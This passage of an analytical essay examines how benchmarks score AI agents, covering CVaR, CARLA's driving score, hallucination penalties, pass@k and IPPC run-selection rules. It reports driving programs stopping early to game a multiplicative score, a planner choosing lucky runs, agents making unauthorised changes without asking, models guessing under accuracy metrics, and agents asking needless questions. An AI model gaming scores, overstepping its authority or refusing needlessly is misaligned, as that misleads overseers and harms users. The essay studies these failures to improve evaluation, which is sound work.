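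*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) rules out Idle differently. It looks for the way of combining several agents into a workflow with the lowest tail risk, but only among combinations that can achieve the objective, so doing nothing isn't an option. It also measures risk from everything the agents do, while accuracy depends only on the final output.

*SHARP* (2026) ranks models by CVaR, but it measures social harms in answers to prompts rather than damage done by agents. Its main measure is the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. For an agent benchmark, it would matter whether the worst cases were whole tasks or individual runs. If testers average each task over many runs before computing the CVaR, the average can hide a disaster that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

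*SHARP* defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above a certain quantile, the value at risk. This matches the integral when losses vary continuously, but not when many runs have the same loss. Bold's loss at the 95% quantile is 0, the loss from a harmless failure, so *SHARP*'s definition averages all of its failures, which are 10% of its runs, and gives a loss of 20 instead of 40. For Careful it gives 0.5 instead of 2. An agent benchmark with few possible outcomes should use the integral or average exactly the worst 5% of runs.

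A quantile on its own is even less suitable. The 5% quantile is 0 for all three agents, because catastrophes make up less than 5% of each agent's runs. It would still be 0 if each catastrophe were worth −1,000,000. The score of the worst possible run reflects how bad a catastrophe is but not how often it happens, so it is −100 for both Bold and Careful, although Bold causes 20 times as many catastrophes.

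### Multiplying success by safety

Some benchmarks multiply instead of subtracting. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score language-model agents on 300 tasks with the formula

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from tool errors that the testers inject. The safety factor drops to 0 if the agent breaks any of 125 rules about forbidden actions, which apply in 86 of the tasks.

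Like completion under policy, this formula gives no credit for a task the agent finished by doing something forbidden, and it doesn't penalize damage in failed runs. If robustness is left out, a harmless failure and a catastrophe both score 0, and Bold gets the highest score.

Robustness changes this slightly. Ye and colleagues injected no errors in their main tests, so the formula sets robustness to 1. A run that completes nothing and breaks no rule then scores $\beta$, while one that breaks a rule scores 0. Bold would still beat Careful unless $\beta$ were above 0.84. This difference disappears in the pass rates, because a run needs a score above 0.75 to pass.

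In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do financial work, certain faults veto a session regardless of its quality. The benchmark also reports the quality score before the veto and how often each veto applied, so readers can tell poor work from good work with a disqualifying fault.

### The cars that stopped early

Driving benchmarks have more experience with multiplication, and it has gone wrong in public. CARLA is a driving simulator with a leaderboard on which driving programs follow set routes through traffic. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for a route was the percentage completed, $R$, times an infraction factor:

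$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. Hitting a pedestrian multiplied the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that completed its route but hit one pedestrian and ran one red light scored 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.

Completion grows steadily with distance, but the infraction factor shrinks exponentially. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect on their own program, whose infractions multiplied its score by about 0.43 for every kilometre. Driving a second kilometre doubled its completion but multiplied its score by 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, so it would have scored higher by stopping after the first.

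More exactly, if $x$ is the fraction of the route completed, $L$ is its length in kilometres and $I$ is the factor per kilometre, the expected score is about

$$100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

which is highest at $x = -1/(L \ln I)$. With $I = 0.43$ and $L = 10.3$, the car should stop after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 kilometres. Driving to the end is best only if $I$ is above 0.907.

Zimmerlin and colleagues then tested this. The program completed 69% of the routes on average and scored 0.96 when it was left to drive on. When they made it stop early, its score rose to 5.10, although it completed only 11% and drove no better.

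*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the program that won the camera-and-sensor track of the 2024 CARLA challenge with a score of 6.87. The program stopped on purpose after 2,100 metres, but only while driving straight, to avoid parking in the middle of an intersection. A version that stopped after 1,300 metres scored 3.93. The difference between stopping at 2,100 and 2,400 metres looks like noise, since three later submissions at each distance averaged 5.87 and 5.80 respectively.

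Zimmerlin and colleagues go further and argue that all the good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. They point out that none completed more than about 18% of its route. This is weaker evidence, since a car that crashes and gets stuck also wouldn't get far. But CARLA's organisers also announced that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving, and they changed the rule in March 2025.

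CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new infraction factor:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

The coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, with coefficients adding up to $k$ per kilometre, its score after a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres is about $100x/(1 + kxL)$. This score always rises with $x$, so the car no longer has a reason to stop at a fixed distance.

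*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) argues that programs now have to reduce collisions to be competitive. Reducing collisions does raise a program's score, but the new scoring rule penalizes a car with several collisions less than the old rule did.

| Pedestrians hit on a completed route | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
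|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 33 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

Under both rules, each additional pedestrian hit lowers the score by less than the one before. Under the new rule, a car that has hit nine people and completed 90% of its route scores 9.0 if it stops. If it finishes the route but hits a tenth person on the way, it scores 9.1. The new rule also penalizes running four stop signs exactly as much as hitting one pedestrian.

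Under either version, a parked car scores 0, and a car that makes any progress on the road scores more than 0, no matter whom it hits. Knox and colleagues tested reward functions by asking how likely success must be before driving beats staying parked. Under both versions of this rule, driving scores higher however unlikely success is. The old rule was too harsh on long journeys and too lenient on collisions, and the revision addressed only the first fault.

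Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies completion by the infraction factor per kilometre instead of the factor for the whole trip. This also removes the reason to stop early, and *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses it for long routes. But a collision lowers the score less on a longer route. With the original factors, hitting one pedestrian on a completed 10-kilometre route leaves a score of $100 \times 0.5^{1/10}$, or 93. Zimmerlin and colleagues used penalties five times as severe in their own test, which would still leave a score of 79.

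Short routes are another way to avoid the problem. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA, uses 220 routes of about 150 metres with one hazard each, so a car has little to gain from stopping partway. Its success rate counts only routes with a perfect driving score of 100. But this means that running a stop sign lowers the success rate as much as hitting a person, and *PlanT 2.0* notes that the severity of a failure does not affect this measure.

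CARLA's results list each type of infraction per kilometre as well as the combined score. A designer could keep the new formula for ranking and add a cap on pedestrian collisions, so that good progress couldn't offset them. The cap should still let a car stop when it has reason to, since a car that can't drive the next stretch safely ought to pull over. The early stoppers were a problem because they chose where to stop by distance, regardless of the road ahead.

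## Giving credit for stopping, asking and declining

An agent abstains when it stops, asks or declines instead of taking an uncertain action, as a car does when it pulls over because it can't drive the next stretch safely. A plain success rate gives abstention the same zero as failure. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ therefore expects $p$ points from trying and none from abstaining, so trying has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the right file, an agent expects a higher score from deleting something than from asking which file the user meant. The 2004 "done" action, which carried no penalty, was worth using only because further moves lost points.

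### The confidence threshold

The remedy is easiest to see with factual questions, where a model either answers or says it doesn't know. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0, and a wrong answer score $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For a model that is right with probability $p$, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying through by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering therefore pays only above confidence $t$.

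With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 95% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, and at 85% it is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5. At exactly 90%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding this rule to mainstream benchmarks and stating it in every question, so that the model knows how sure it has to be. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The formula gives 3, the figure in their later work.)

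A designer can encourage the same behaviour by giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. This version is easier to explain because, if $t = 0.9$, taking 90% of the marks is plainly better than making a guess that is 85% likely to be right. But a model that never answers would then score 0.9, which would look like strong performance on a leaderboard.

A high threshold also needs a reliable answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If all of those errors were wrong answer keys, a model that always gave the true answer would score only 0.935 − 9 × 0.065 = 0.35 at a 90% threshold. Above a threshold of 93.5%, it would score higher by declining every question.

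### Asking before acting

An action can fail harmlessly or cause a catastrophe, so it needs one more number than an answer does. Suppose it succeeds with probability $p$, which earns 1, and causes a catastrophe with probability $q$, which costs $C$. Otherwise nothing happens. If a clarifying question is worth $s$, asking wins when

$$s > p - qC \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad C > \frac{p-s}{q}$$

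In a hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to delete the old copy of a customer database, but two copies have similar names. If the agent acts without asking, it has a 95% chance of deleting the old copy, a 1% chance of destroying the only good one, and a 4% chance of getting an error message. A finished task scores 1 and an error scores 0. Asking would show which copy to delete but take some of the user's time, so it scores 0.8. Asking has the higher expected score if the penalty for a catastrophe is more than (0.95 − 0.8)/0.01 = 15. With a penalty of 100, acting has an expected score of −0.05.

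If the benchmark gives no credit for asking, the agent scores higher by deleting a copy until the penalty for a catastrophe reaches 95, even though asking is the better choice for any penalty between 15 and 95.

The rule for answers is the special case in which $s = 0$, $q = 1-p$ and $C = t/(1-t)$. In that case, confidence alone determines whether to answer, but it isn't enough to determine whether to take an action. An agent told to act only when it is at least 90% sure of success would go ahead with the deletion. It would also refuse to try a harmless repair with a 60% chance of working, even if it had nobody to ask.

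A fixed credit for asking is easy to exploit. An agent that asked a question on every task and did no work would score 0.8, which beats the 0.70 that Careful earned at a penalty of 100. A better design has a simulated user answer the question, lets the agent carry on, and deducts a small amount $k$ for the interruption. If the agent then succeeds with probability $p'$ and causes a catastrophe with probability $q'$, asking is worth

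$$s = p' - q'C - k$$

In the database example, a clear reply might give $p' = 1$ and $q' = 0$, so $k = 0.2$ produces the value of 0.8. An agent that asks unnecessarily gains no information and loses the 0.2.

### Do common benchmarks reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues use the threshold argument to explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They argue that a model's initial training makes some errors unavoidable, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from patterns in other text. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers judge their models mostly by accuracy, which favours guessing. They prove this in a few lines. Every question has some answer that might be right, so giving that answer has a better chance of scoring than saying "I don't know", which never scores.

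They also surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, gives a faulty software patch the same score as an admission that the agent couldn't fix the bug. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies out of ten. Its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one containing hallucinations, so guessing probably raises scores there too. The survey covers headline benchmarks only. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know" as the correct answer.

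The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the scoring causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate their effects empirically. Either could explain why a model invents a birthday. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that new scoring rules affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Even where it isn't, new rules would give developers who select and tune models by their scores less reason to favour the ones that guess.

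*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests the incentive more directly. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a check, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell in the table gives the score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
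|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would drop the check for all four models if they scored by accuracy, but keep it if they subtracted a point per mistake, even when the questions don't mention the penalty. Mentioning the penalty also makes the models abstain more sensibly without the check, and Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.22.

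Kalai and colleagues also report that the check raises scores under plain accuracy if the question tells the model to guess. But for that condition they changed the check to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so it is a largely different intervention.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher than they did, much as Idle scored higher than the working agents under several rules for weighing catastrophes.

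Benchmark designers face a dilemma over whether to state the penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask something. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up answers in a set of documents, and doesn't tell them the penalty. It deducts 4 points per mistake, which implies an 80% threshold, and so measures the caution that customers would actually get. Agent benchmarks should probably include some tasks with an unstated penalty too, because a user who asks an agent to tidy up won't add that wiping a backup counts as much as 100 tasks.

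### How often models guess when they don't know

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a benchmark that does penalize guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, under an instruction to answer only if they are confident. The main score is

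$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The benchmark deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, and gives zero for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth.

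The firm separately reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. The rest are partly correct answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, lists the lowest rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. (Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.) Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is about 69% of the 32% it didn't get right.

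Which of these models ranks first also depends on the score used. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%. Fable 5.1's accuracy is nine points higher than Carbon's, but its main score is eight points lower. The two would tie if each mistake were penalized by roughly half a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold for answering of about 35%.

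A model can get a hallucination rate close to zero by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The firm's overall Intelligence Index now counts both accuracy and avoiding hallucinations. Raschka, who writes about language models, gives their weights as 10% and 5%. With these weights, how likely a guess must be to be right before it raises the index depends on the model's other results. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, answers half of the rest wrongly and declines the others, one more guess raises its index only if it is at least 77% likely to be right. This is a real change from the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues surveyed.

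These results all concern wrong answers, so they are evidence about how to score guesses but not about catastrophic actions. A reader can check a doubtful date before relying on it. A model that declines to guess a date might still delete a folder without asking when it works as an agent.

### Agents that act without asking

SABench, the set of office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, includes 45 ambiguous requests that test whether agents ask before acting. The agents were instructed to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous instead of guessing. Across 495 runs of these tasks, they changed something without asking in 192 (38.8%), asked a suitable question in 281, and did neither in 22. The share of runs with a change made without asking ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2.

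The agents did much better when the ambiguity was easy to see. They acted without asking in 11% of runs where the item stood alone, 62% where related items were spread across several tools, and 76% where the item belonged to a thread or a recurring series. The instruction was the same throughout, so the agents probably failed to notice the ambiguity more often than they ignored the instruction. Only eight tasks involved a thread or series, so the 76% figure is only a rough estimate.

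Some of the labels are also debatable. In a sample of tasks judged by people, a clear majority emerged on 13 requests labelled ambiguous, and for 10 of those the majority agreed that the agent needed to ask a question. The 38.8% is good evidence that agents act when they should ask, but like SABench's other figures, it doesn't measure how often agents cause catastrophes.

### Needless questions

An agent could avoid all of those mistakes by asking about everything. To detect this, a benchmark needs control tasks that the agent can solve safely without help, such as SABench's clear tasks. On these tasks, SABench records a needless question when an agent changes nothing, misses the goal and ends by asking something. The rate of needless questions ranges from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also made the fewest unauthorised changes of any model.

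Which Gemini model is better at judging when to ask depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. If 10 requests in 100 are ambiguous, these rates imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro would act without asking on two of them and Gemini 3 Flash on four, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would also ask roughly 13 more needless questions. That is six or seven extra needless questions for each additional ambiguous request it asks about, which is worthwhile if asking saves a backup but annoying if it only gets an email filed correctly.

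*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested an instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks, chosen partly because they were risky, it had these effects:

| Model | Runs with an unauthorised change | Goal reached | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% | 1.1 |
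| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% | 0.8 |

The last column applies the break-even formula to the published figures. For GPT-5.4, the instruction is worthwhile if an unauthorised change is more than 1.3 times as bad as an unfinished task.

The drop in completed tasks is larger than the overall rate suggests, because the 45 ambiguous tasks always count as completed and the whole loss falls on the other 70. GPT-5.4 left about 19 more of those unfinished, or 27%. However, the loss would be smaller in an office, where a one-word reply from the user would often have let the agent finish. The benchmark ends the run when the agent asks, so a test with a simulated user would give a fairer figure.

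It is harder to judge when a model has declined a factual question needlessly, because one model may be able to answer a question that another can't. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and warns that declining this often limits a model's usefulness. That may well be true, but the models might have got most of those questions wrong if they had answered.

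One way to check whether a model was right to decline questions is to tell it to guess anyway. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 normally declined about 33% of the questions. When the instructions told it always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it guessed right on roughly a quarter of the questions it would normally have declined. Most of its caution was therefore justified, because when a wrong answer loses one point, guesses must be right 50% of the time to break even.

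For agents, the designer can pair each ambiguous task with a nearly identical clear one. One version of the deletion task would have two similar copies of the database, and the other would have a single old copy and a verified backup. The agent gets credit for the pair only if it asks in the first version and finishes the second without asking. An agent that always asks or never asks therefore scores zero. This matters more if developers train on the task, because *KARL* (2026) reports that simple rewards for abstaining can lead a model to decline nearly everything.

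## Counting repeated attempts and averaging across tasks

An agent can avoid some bad runs by stopping or asking. If a benchmark lets it repeat a task and drop some of the results, it can also leave bad runs out of its score. Repeating tasks is useful because one run is weak evidence about a policy whose results vary. But the benchmark then has to combine the runs into one score per task, and the task scores into one score per agent, and either step can hide a catastrophe.

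### The last 30 runs

The 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition asked for 30 runs of each problem and, if a planner made more, counted only the last 30. The 2014 competition kept this rule, and a planner could look at its results so far before deciding whether to stop. While preparing their own entry, Keller and Geißer noticed that the best policy was no longer the best way to win, as they describe in *Better Be Lucky Than Good* (2015).

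In their example, an agent has to cross a small map and can get through the middle row at three places. The agent loses 1 point per step and a run lasts 40 steps, so an agent that gets stuck loses 40 points.

| Route | Chance of getting stuck | Reward if it gets through | Reward if stuck | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | −6 | −40 | −12.8 |
| Middle | 50% | −4 | −40 | −22 |
| Risky | 80% | −2 | −40 | −32.4 |

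If every run counts, the safe route is best. Now suppose only the last run counts, and the agent can stop after any run, up to a maximum number of runs. We can find the best strategy by working backwards.

With one run left, the agent takes the safe route and expects −12.8. With two left, it can try a route, keep the result if it gets through, and otherwise fall back on the final run. Getting stuck now leaves it with an expected −12.8 instead of −40, so the three routes are worth

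$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safe:}\quad & 0.8 \times (-6) + 0.2 \times (-12.8) = -7.36\\
\text{middle:}\quad & 0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times (-12.8) = -8.40\\
\text{risky:}\quad & 0.2 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times (-12.8) = -10.64
\end{aligned}$$

The safe route is still best, but by a much smaller margin. With three runs left, getting stuck leaves the agent with −7.36, and the middle route is best. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the agent stops as soon as it gets through.

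| Runs left | Value after getting stuck | Safe | Middle | Risky | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −12.80 | −22.00 | −32.40 | Safe |
| 2 | −12.80 | −7.36 | −8.40 | −10.64 | Safe |
| 3 | −7.36 | −6.27 | −5.68 | −6.29 | Middle |
| 4 | −5.68 | −5.94 | −4.84 | −4.94 | Middle |
| 5 | −4.84 | −5.77 | −4.42 | −4.27 | Risky |
| 6 | −4.27 | −5.65 | −4.14 | −3.82 | Risky |

The risky route, on which the agent gets stuck four times in five, beats the middle one whenever the value after getting stuck is above about −5.3. Extra runs only raise that value, so with five or more runs left the agent should always take the risky route.

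An agent that follows this strategy with six runs allowed makes about three runs on average and gets stuck in about two of them, but it is stuck in the run that counts only 0.64% of the time. If getting stuck meant wrecking a robot, the agent would wreck about two robots for each published result, compared with one for every five results for an agent that took the safe route once. Its score would rise from −12.8 to −3.8.

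### What the rule did in 2014

With 30 counted runs the trick is much harder, because the agent needs a lucky streak rather than one lucky run, but it can still wait for such a streak. On the safe route it gets stuck six times in 30 runs on average, but more than six times in about 40% of such batches. A planner can avoid publishing most of those batches by continuing until its last 30 runs are at least average. Keller and Geißer prove that, with unlimited runs, the best strategy's average approaches the reward of the luckiest possible run, which is −2 in the example.

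PROST, the planner Keller and Geißer entered in 2014, mostly used a more modest rule borrowed from the secretary problem, a puzzle about hiring when each candidate must be accepted or rejected on the spot. It went through roughly the first 37% of the possible 30-run sequences without stopping, then stopped as soon as its latest 30 runs scored better than every earlier sequence. It never deliberately chose a worse policy in the hope of a lucky result. Keller and Geißer worked out most of that theory after the competition.

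Keller and Geißer recalculated the official scores in *IPPC Discrete Track Results* (Sanner, Grzes and Hoey, 2014) as if both versions of PROST had stopped after 30 runs, and the final scores changed little.

| Planner | Official score | With PROST stopping at 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| PROST 2014 | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| PROST 2011 | 0.769 | 0.773 |
| G-Pack | 0.734 | 0.739 |

The order stays the same, but on some individual problems PROST's average was far above what its policy could be expected to earn, and Keller and Geißer warn other researchers not to use those results for comparison. They also suspect that the overall effect looks small because the competition's baseline was so poor. A very low baseline stretches the scale, so differences between good planners shrink to almost nothing.

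Geißer and colleagues report that in the 2018 competition, planners had to declare before each run whether it would count. The organisers also raised the number of counted runs from 30 to 75. Because a planner could no longer choose which runs counted after seeing the results, the policy with the highest expected reward was again the best one to use.

This corrects the average but still leaves the uncounted runs unrecorded. That doesn't matter in a simulator, where a practice run can't hurt anyone. But an agent practising on a real mailbox may send real emails, and declaring the run practice beforehand doesn't undo them.

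### One success or all successes

Language-model agents don't usually choose which of their runs count, but their testers do. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. The second came into use with τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then

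$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

An agent with an 80% chance of success has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%.

Testers don't know $p$, so they make $n$ runs, count the successes $c$, and ask what would happen if they drew $k$ of those runs at random:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

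With 6 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Four of them contain no successes and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%.

Testers have to compute these figures for each task and then average them. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while a second solves each task half of the time. Both have a success rate of 50%. The first has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%, but the second has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

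The second pattern is a problem. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, they found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on other runs. They measure consistency by averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. The first of the two agents would score 1 and the second 0. But an agent that failed every run would also score 1, and so would one that completed every run but wiped the backups each time.

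Although pass^k is very strict, it does not measure safety. Bold and Careful, the two working agents from the comparison of rules for weighing catastrophes, show why. Bold succeeds in 90% of its runs and causes a catastrophe in 2%, while Careful succeeds in 80% and causes one in 0.1%. For simplicity, each agent's rates are the same on every task.

| | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 99.97% |
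| pass^5 | 59% | 33% |
| At least one catastrophe in five runs | 9.6% | 0.5% |

Bold wins on both pass^k and pass@k. Like a plain success rate, pass^k does not measure catastrophes. Under pass@k, a catastrophic failure does not lower the score if another attempt succeeds.

This matters most for weak agents that get many tries. For example, an agent might succeed in 30% of its attempts, cause a catastrophe in 10% and fail harmlessly in the rest. If it can try up to ten times at each task and stops at the first success, it completes 97% of its tasks but also causes about one catastrophe for every three tasks.

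### When a failed attempt is free

Pass@k can be a reasonable measure when an agent writes programs in a sealed environment and a reliable test picks out one that works, because the bad drafts waste only computing time. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) evaluates agents this way on machine-learning competitions, scoring each run by its best valid attempt. An attempt that crashes gets no score but still uses up one of the agent's turns.

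The argument depends on users discarding failed attempts as the tester does. If they run the agent in a throwaway copy and transfer only the finished work, damage inside the copy doesn't affect them. If the agent works on the live database, they have no equivalent of the tester's reset. A catastrophe in a discarded attempt should therefore count unless the benchmark's documentation says that the agent must run in a throwaway copy. Even then, it should count if its effects would extend outside the copy, as a sent email would.

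The simplest way to do this is to keep two separate totals. Success can follow whatever retry rule suits the task, but the catastrophe rate should cover every attempt, including the crashed and abandoned ones. With a catastrophe rate of $c$ per attempt, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-c)^k$$

For 20 attempts, this is 33% for Bold and 2% for Careful. Testers could plot it beside pass@k, since both rise with every extra attempt, to show readers how much risk comes with each increase in the chance of success.

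The 2023 International Planning Competition went to the opposite extreme for software failures. Under the rules of its probabilistic track, a planner that crashed or ran out of time in any one of 50 runs scored zero for the whole problem. A planner with a 1% chance of crashing in each run would therefore score zero on about 40% of problems. But if the planner ran without fault and steered a simulated vehicle into disaster, that run only lowered its average. A benchmark could instead forgive software crashes and give zero for a task on which any attempt ends in catastrophe.

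### Putting different problems on one scale

Averaging raw rewards across problems is misleading because the problems use different scales. *IPPC 2014 Final Results Analysis (and 2011 Comparison)* (Sanner, 2014) reports that in 2014 the top two planners were 38 points apart on one teaching problem and 0.2 points apart on one Tireworld problem. If the raw rewards were added up, the teaching problem would account for almost all of the difference between the two planners' totals.

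Since 2011 the probabilistic competition has therefore normalised the scores. A planner's score for a problem is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r - r_{\text{base}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the planner's average reward. The baseline, $r_{\text{base}}$, is the average reward of a random policy or a do-nothing policy, whichever is higher, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average reward anyone achieved. A planner that matches the baseline scores 0, and the best entrant scores 1.

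The best entrant may not be any good, however. Geißer and colleagues show what can go wrong with two invented planners and two problems.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Baseline | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on problem 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Reward on problem 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total, best entrant = 1** | **1.50** | **1.20** | 0 | |
| **Total, optimum = 1** | **0.55** | **1.01** | 0 | 2 |

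Dividing each planner's result by the better of the two gives A 5/5 + 1/2 = 1.50 and B 1/5 + 2/2 = 1.20. Dividing by the optimum instead gives A 5/100 + 1/2 = 0.55 and B 1/100 + 2/2 = 1.01, which puts B ahead. Both planners did terribly on the first problem, but A did slightly better and so gained a lead of 0.8 on that problem under the first method.

Something similar may have happened on one of the 2014 Tireworld problems. PROST averaged 30.13 points and G-Pack −36.43, while Sanner puts the optimum at about 72.8. A run that didn't reach the destination earned −40, so PROST must have failed in about four runs out of ten. It would still have received full marks unless one of the lower-ranked planners beat it. If −40 had counted as 0 and the optimum as 1, PROST would have scored about 0.62.

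Someone reading only the normalised scores can't tell whether a planner with a score of 1 always arrives or is just the best of several that usually fail to arrive.

### What the floor hides

Another problem is at the bottom of the scale, where a planner that does worse than the baseline gets 0, however much worse it does. The 2011 organisers explain that they didn't want to penalise a planner for trying a problem and failing when another could skip it and get 0. This was also the reason for counting negative scores as zero in 2004. They thought it unlikely that a planner would do worse than acting at random or doing nothing.

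On hard problems, planners fairly often completed their runs without beating the baseline. Geißer and colleagues reran the leading planners of 2018 with some of their bugs fixed. One of them, SOGBOFA, completed its 75 runs on 17 problems that no other planner completed, but it beat the baseline on only five.

A family of problems from 2018 shows why the floor matters. The red-finned blue-eye is a critically endangered fish that lives in a few springs in Queensland, Australia. The planner has to keep the species alive for up to 120 steps by removing or poisoning an invasive competitor, or by moving the fish to other springs. Extinction, the closest these competitions come to a true catastrophe, carries what Geißer and colleagues call a "disproportionately high penalty".

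Geißer and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty or the raw rewards, so the figures here are invented. Suppose extinction deducts 1,000 points and nothing else affects the reward.

| Policy | Runs ending in extinction | Average reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entrant | 10% | −100 | 1 |
| Second entrant | 30% | −300 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing (baseline) | 50% | −500 | 0 |
| Third entrant | 60% | −600 | 0 |
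| Fourth entrant | 100% | −1,000 | 0 |

The fourth entrant wipes out the species every time and gets the same score as the third entrant and a planner that never started. The best entrant gets full marks even though it loses the species in one run out of ten.

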